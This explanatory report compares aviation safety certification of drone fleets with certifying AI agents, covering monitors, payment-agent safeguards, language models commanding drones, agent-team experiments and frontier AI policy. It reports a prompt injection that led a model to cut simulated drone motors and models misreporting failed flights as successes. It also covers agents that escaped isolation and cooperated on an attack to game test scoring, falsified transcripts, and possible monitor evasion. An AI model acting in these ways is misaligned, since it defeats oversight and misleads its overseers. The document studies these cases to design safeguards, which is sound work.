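Nobody appears to be responsible for how fleets from different companies behave together. Each company is responsible only for its own aircraft system, and approval of a traffic service covers how it compares flight plans but not how drones resolve conflicts in flight. Butler and colleagues describe the FAA as responsible for certification, operating rules and airspace, and ASTM, IEEE, SAE and ISO as writing technical standards, but they mention no body that approves the combined behavior of several fleets. They estimate that methods for certifying a system from evidence about its parts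 will take four to six years to develop, so they would be ready between 2030 and 2032.

A regulator could still approve vehicles one at a time if every vehicle had to follow the same public contract. TCAS is a precedent, because each aircraft gets its own approval and the units coordinate by a common rule. A contract for drones would have to specify the minimum braking that neighbours can count on, which way each drone turns or climbs, which drone goes first, and what happens when messages fail. Traffic services could partly address the problem of a third aircraft by limiting how many drones approach a junction at once.

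Companies might object that a fixed contract would prevent learned policies from finding better solutions, such as the roundabout that emerged among the F-16s. The contract could apply only when a monitor trips, although if several drones' monitors tripped together, those drones would all follow a rule designed mainly for pairs. Someone would also have to test the contract in dense traffic and revise it when near-collision records from several companies reveal a flaw. The FAA and EASA seem best placed to do this, since a standards body can write the rule but cannot make every operator follow it. Neither agency appears to have proposed such a contract for drones that use learned policies.

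## What carries over to certifying AI agents

Rival drone fleets need a common rule for their encounters, and AI agents from different companies may need one too. AI agents are systems, mostly built on language models, that pursue tasks through many actions with little supervision. They write code, buy things and run other software. Inspectors have no full description of correct behaviour to check these agents against, just as they have none for a learned separation policy.

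Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that powerful AI is best compared to cars, airplanes or drugs, and that AI regulation should follow the model of agencies such as the FAA.

Aviation regulators are also cautious about such models. mefby quotes EASA's June draft as placing artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any task, outside "the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The quotation is second-hand, and EASA's own announcement of the draft doesn't mention general AI. According to mefby, the draft does cover today's large language models.

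According to *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026), under the draft EASA would treat a general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because the company using it has no control over how its developer built it. The model could reach Level D at most, and would not be allowed to contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. An applicant could perhaps use a language model to suggest delivery routes, but would have to base every safety claim on other parts of the system.

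### Six elements that could transfer

The table applies six elements of aviation practice to two kinds of agent. The examples are illustrative.

| Element | An agent that pays invoices | An agent that writes software |
|---|---|---|
| Declared domain | Approved suppliers, one currency, up to $5,000 per invoice | One program, with no access to customer data |
| Assurance scaled to harm | More evidence for sending payments than for drafting them | More evidence for hospital software than for a game |
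| Untrusted model inside trusted limits | A separate program checks and sends each payment | The agent works on an isolated computer, and a separate system installs approved changes |
| Certified service between agents | A shared record stops two agents from paying the same invoice | A shared record stops two agents from changing the same file at once |
| Incident reporting | Wrong payments, and wrong requests that the monitor blocked | Harmful changes, and attempts to leave the isolated computer |
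| Authority to ground a fleet | A regulator orders the provider to withdraw a faulty version | The same |

How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on what its owner allows it to do, so the same language model could need very different amounts of evidence for two different jobs. EASA gave the Asian and Pacific authorities a similar rule for AI tools. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output unchecked in a safety-related activity, the evidence has to match the risk. Under that rule, an agent that drafts payments for an accountant to check in full would need little evidence, while an agent that sends the money itself would need far more.

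The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), an opinion article about air taxis, separates the ability to make a decision from the authority to make it. It also asks whether a permission remains valid when data quality or software behaviour changes. Both points apply to AI agents. A payment agent may be able to add a supplier, but its owner can reserve that decision for a person. The owner can also suspend the agent's authority to pay whenever the purchasing records are offline.

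### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 40 supplier invoices a day, averaging $1,000 each. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching order and requests a payment. It has no access to the bank account. A conventional program, the monitor, holds the bank credentials and accepts a request only if:

- the supplier and its account number are on a list that only people can change;
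- the amount is no more than $5,000 and matches an order;
- the warehouse has recorded the delivery;
- nobody has already paid the invoice; and
- accepted requests total no more than $10,000 in any hour.

Each accepted payment then waits four hours before the money leaves. The recovery function blocks new requests, cancels the waiting payments and alerts a person. If the agent develops a fault that all five checks miss, the largest possible loss is about:

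*r* × (*T* − *H*)

Here *r* is the hourly limit, *T* is the number of hours from the first wrong request until somebody triggers the recovery function, and *H* is the waiting time. If *T* is less than *H*, the company loses nothing.

A company that can tolerate a loss of $50,000 must therefore find the fault within nine hours. A daily comparison with the bank statement could take 24 hours to find it, by which time $200,000 might be lost. The company could check the statement three times a day instead, or lengthen the wait. The nine-hour limit corresponds to the edge of a drone's recoverable set, but the company calculates it from its payment limits instead of from braking distances.

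The monitor is only as reliable as its records. If the agent that makes the payments also places the orders, it can create an order to match its payment, so comparing the two is no longer an independent check. Boeing and Collins had a similar problem because their network and their monitor both relied on the intruder's radio reports.

False alarms take up staff time here too. If the monitor wrongly rejects 2 percent of requests, a company with 40 invoices a day would have about one false alarm a day. A company with 4,000 would have 80, which would take one person nearly seven hours at five minutes each.

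Freezing payments is a good fallback for a day, but over a month unpaid suppliers stop delivering and unpaid staff leave. So the recovery function also needs a list of essential payments, such as wages and rent, that conventional software can make without the agent.

Several agents working together can cause problems that a single agent would not. Twenty agents, each limited to sending $10,000 an hour, could together send $200,000, so the company also needs a combined limit. Two agents could also see that the same invoice is unpaid and both pay it. A shared service could prevent this by requiring an agent to reserve the invoice number before requesting payment. Drone traffic services solve the same problem with a directory that accepts only one of two conflicting flight plans.

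### Language models in command of drones

Ramos Silva and Burke tested this kind of arrangement on aircraft. A language model on the ground sent high-level commands, such as "take off" or "fly to this point", to a server. The server checked each command against fixed limits on altitude, speed and position before passing it to a conventional autopilot. The researchers ran 1,010 simulated flights and scored them from flight records. On one of two widely used autopilots, eight of eleven models passed at least 90 percent of six routine missions.

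In 110 trials that involved leaving the permitted zone, the models declined 48 times and the server's fixed limits blocked the other 62 attempts. If those 62 were independent samples, they would only show with 95 percent confidence that the server's failure rate is below about 5 percent. But an inspector can also read the server's rules, because they are ordinary code.

Another safeguard that failed was a one-time code, which the server required from the model before carrying out a dangerous command such as cutting the motors. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in a model's input, the model returned the code and cut the simulated drone's motors. Letting a payment agent confirm its own requests would add just as little protection. The confirmation has to come from a person or from a program that the agent cannot influence.

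The models also reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. In 28 of those cases, Ramos Silva and Burke traced the error to a message from their own server. Most often, the server had replied "success" when it accepted a movement command, before the drone had moved. A company should therefore judge a payment agent by bank records and make sure the company's software distinguishes an accepted payment from a completed one.

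The models were also poor at timing. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. So conventional software should control anything with a deadline, including the four-hour wait before a payment.

The server resembles the monitor in ASTM's F3269 standard, but Ramos Silva and Burke point out two differences. They did not develop the server to an assurance level set by a formal safety assessment, and it mostly refuses a bad command instead of handing control to a recovery function. Refusal may be enough for a drone that can hover, but not for one that is about to hit something. Partway through the experiments, the researchers fixed mistakes that testing had found in the server, including a ceiling check that could have hidden a breach of the permitted zone. Their real flights took place in netted cages, with a safety pilot ready to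 cut the power.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda that would give foundation models less control. A foundation model is a large model trained for many uses, such as a language model. In the proposed design, it helps turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects, positions and rules, which conventional software can check. A learned controller, rather than the foundation model, directly controls the vehicle and runs inside a simplex architecture.

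The description comes with a contract, which states the conditions under which the model should work and what it should output. For the payment agent, the contract might require a readable scan and an output with four fields: supplier, amount, currency and due date. Each field would include an uncertainty estimate and the place on the invoice where the model found it. If the scan is unreadable, the model should return "unknown" instead of guessing.

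This gives the monitor something definite to check, although a well-formed record can still be false. If the model reads $1,500 as $7,500, only a comparison with the order or a limit on the amount will catch the mistake. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors carry over into such descriptions, and say that other software should not treat the descriptions as unquestionable. They also list open problems in writing specifications, combining different kinds of evidence and certifying a system throughout its life. Their agenda is a reasoned plan, but it doesn't yet show that the complete design works.

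### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation's methods suit payments well because amounts can be added together, a ledger records each payment, and a bank can delay it. Many other tasks lack these advantages.

Physics limits how far a drone can move before its monitor's next check, but not how much damage one changed line of code can do. The change might do nothing, or it might expose every customer's password. A company can set its own limit, for instance by installing each change on 10 of its 1,000 servers first. That limits the number of servers affected, but not the value of the data on them.

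An agent's domain is also hard to declare. A weight estimator has 14 inputs with upper and lower limits, while an agent that browses the web may encounter any text that anyone has written. Restricting the agent's tools helps, but they can be combined in many ways. Ramos Silva and Burke's server offers 98 tools, so a sequence of ten commands could take about 80 billion billion forms, even before counting different altitudes, places and speeds. Many of these are harmless, and a monitor can check each command separately, but a series of acceptable commands can still have an unacceptable result.

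Some actions can't be undone. A company can cancel a pending payment, but it can't recall a customer list that an agent has emailed to a stranger. Delaying every email by four hours would give a person time to stop it, but would make the agent useless for urgent work. It might be more practical to delay only messages with attachments or new recipients, though the rest would still carry some risk.

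Stopping can also be dangerous. If an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new system and the monitor stops it halfway, both systems may be left with incomplete records. A recovery function would have to restore the old system, so someone must have copied the records and tested the restoration beforehand. Nobody can prepare such a fallback for every task a general-purpose agent might be given.

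Operating experience is less useful when providers replace their models often. If 1,000 companies each used the same model for 40 payments a day, they would need 75 days without a mistake to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in a million payments is wrong. If the provider replaced the model every two months, the count would always restart before it finished. Customers may also learn little about what has changed. Butler and colleagues warn that drone developers increasingly depend on AI services whose workings they cannot inspect. Evidence about the monitor remains valid after a replacement, provided that the new model doesn't violate an assumption on which that evidence depends.

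A capable model may also detect its monitor and work around it, which is hardly a concern with a small network that only sets a drone's speed.

These objections are much stronger against a general-purpose assistant than against an agent with one job and few permissions. An owner can answer several of them by removing permissions, but many companies buy agents to handle varied work without a new program for each task.

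### When agents act in groups

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

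Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they cooperated to find a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack more to learn how the scoring worked than to steal the answers. Some agents also took risks with their own tasks to produce information for the group. An evaluator who tested one agent alone could not have observed this cooperation.

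The incident is strong evidence that a group of agents can make an isolation assumption fail. OpenAI's safeguards relied on that assumption much as a drone operator's safety case might rely on planning and braking failing independently. The agents began using the message board three days before the attack, so a monitor watching for traffic between them would have had far more time to respond than one that prevents drone collisions.

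METR's account has limits. The inquiry covered a few days in July and missed a small fraction of the agents' activity. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the large volume of material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that any redaction important to its conclusions was explained.

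A group can also become less safe without any attack or forbidden communication. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine built on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

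The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the result showed which one the agents put first. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even perfect software that treated only 27 of the sick patients would have spent an average of $1,445 per patient.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on one task.

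In the sepsis task, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's estimated advantage across all models fell from 24 percentage points to 4.

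Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap between teams and the single agent in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole product's safety and could change any part of it. This brought teams up to the single agent's level in the sepsis task and close to that level with most models in the news task.

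The result supports the FAA's principle that one integrator should be responsible for a whole aircraft system. It is less helpful when agents belong to rival companies, because neither company would let the other's agent change its software. The evidence also calls for caution because all the agents used Anthropic's Claude models, another Claude model judged from the transcripts which agent had tested or fixed what, and in the news task the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

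### Proposals for regulating frontier AI

Policy proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Amodei's proposal explicitly borrows from aviation. It would require technical testing and auditing, and let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that developers should publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of them.

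Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies that either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). Aviation instead sets the required rigour by what would happen if a particular function failed. A small company's payment agent could therefore fall outside Anthropic's rules even if it had access to thousands of bank accounts. However, a regulator can apply a computing threshold before anyone knows what jobs a model will do, which is an advantage.

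Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The size thresholds partly address this because they would exempt small developers, but a rival just above them would have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic with less money.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also called for government power to block risky training. Aviation has no close equivalent, because regulators generally let a manufacturer build a prototype, and they control when it flies. The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for acting earlier with AI, since the agents did harm during a test inside the company, whereas a prototype aircraft can't hurt the public while it is still in the hangar.

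Other measures resemble aviation practice but may not come from it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Hiring an auditor does not by itself give anyone the power to keep a product out of use. EASA has that power, since it audits a software project to decide whether to grant a certificate, and a company cannot use the product without one.

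The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposed framework for mandatory evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate each model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on whether the agency had enough staff. Slow certification is a drawback, as Daedalean's traffic detector shows, but aviation rules keep a product out of service until the regulator finishes.

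Congress is considering a bill with some of the same elements. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and that its subjects include oversight of frontier models and independent evaluation.

European rules deal with responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. They must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The report compares these measures with best practice in "other safety-critical industries", a looser connection to aviation than Amodei's. Naming the people responsible could reduce the diffusion of responsibility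 that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of agents, though their experiments didn't test human organisations.

Incident investigation may be the easiest practice to copy, because it doesn't depend on a recoverable set or a declared domain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so investigators could first publish the basic facts from a narrower one. US accident investigators did much the same with their preliminary report on the Orlando drone show.

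Investigators would need records that agents cannot alter, since METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the agent transcripts it evaluated. Investigators would also need to be told about incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the July attack to the European AI Office and the public, while recent assessments suggest that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

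Technical standards for connecting agents to other software already exist. The open Model Context Protocol, for example, lets a company describe its software's functions once so that any compatible application can offer them to a language model. It resembles the common message formats of drone traffic management, but using it doesn't make an agent safe. Ramos Silva and Burke started from an existing drone server that used the protocol, and had to add the boundary checks and the confirmation step themselves.

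Grounding a fleet of agents also requires someone who can carry out the order. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer, although stopping thousands of payment agents on payday would also do harm. Nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that runs on a customer's machine, and three of the models that flew Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated drones ran on a laptop. To ground such copies, a regulator would have to act through the services the agents depend on. It could, for example, require banks to refuse requests from a grounded version, if each request carried a reliable record of the version that made it.
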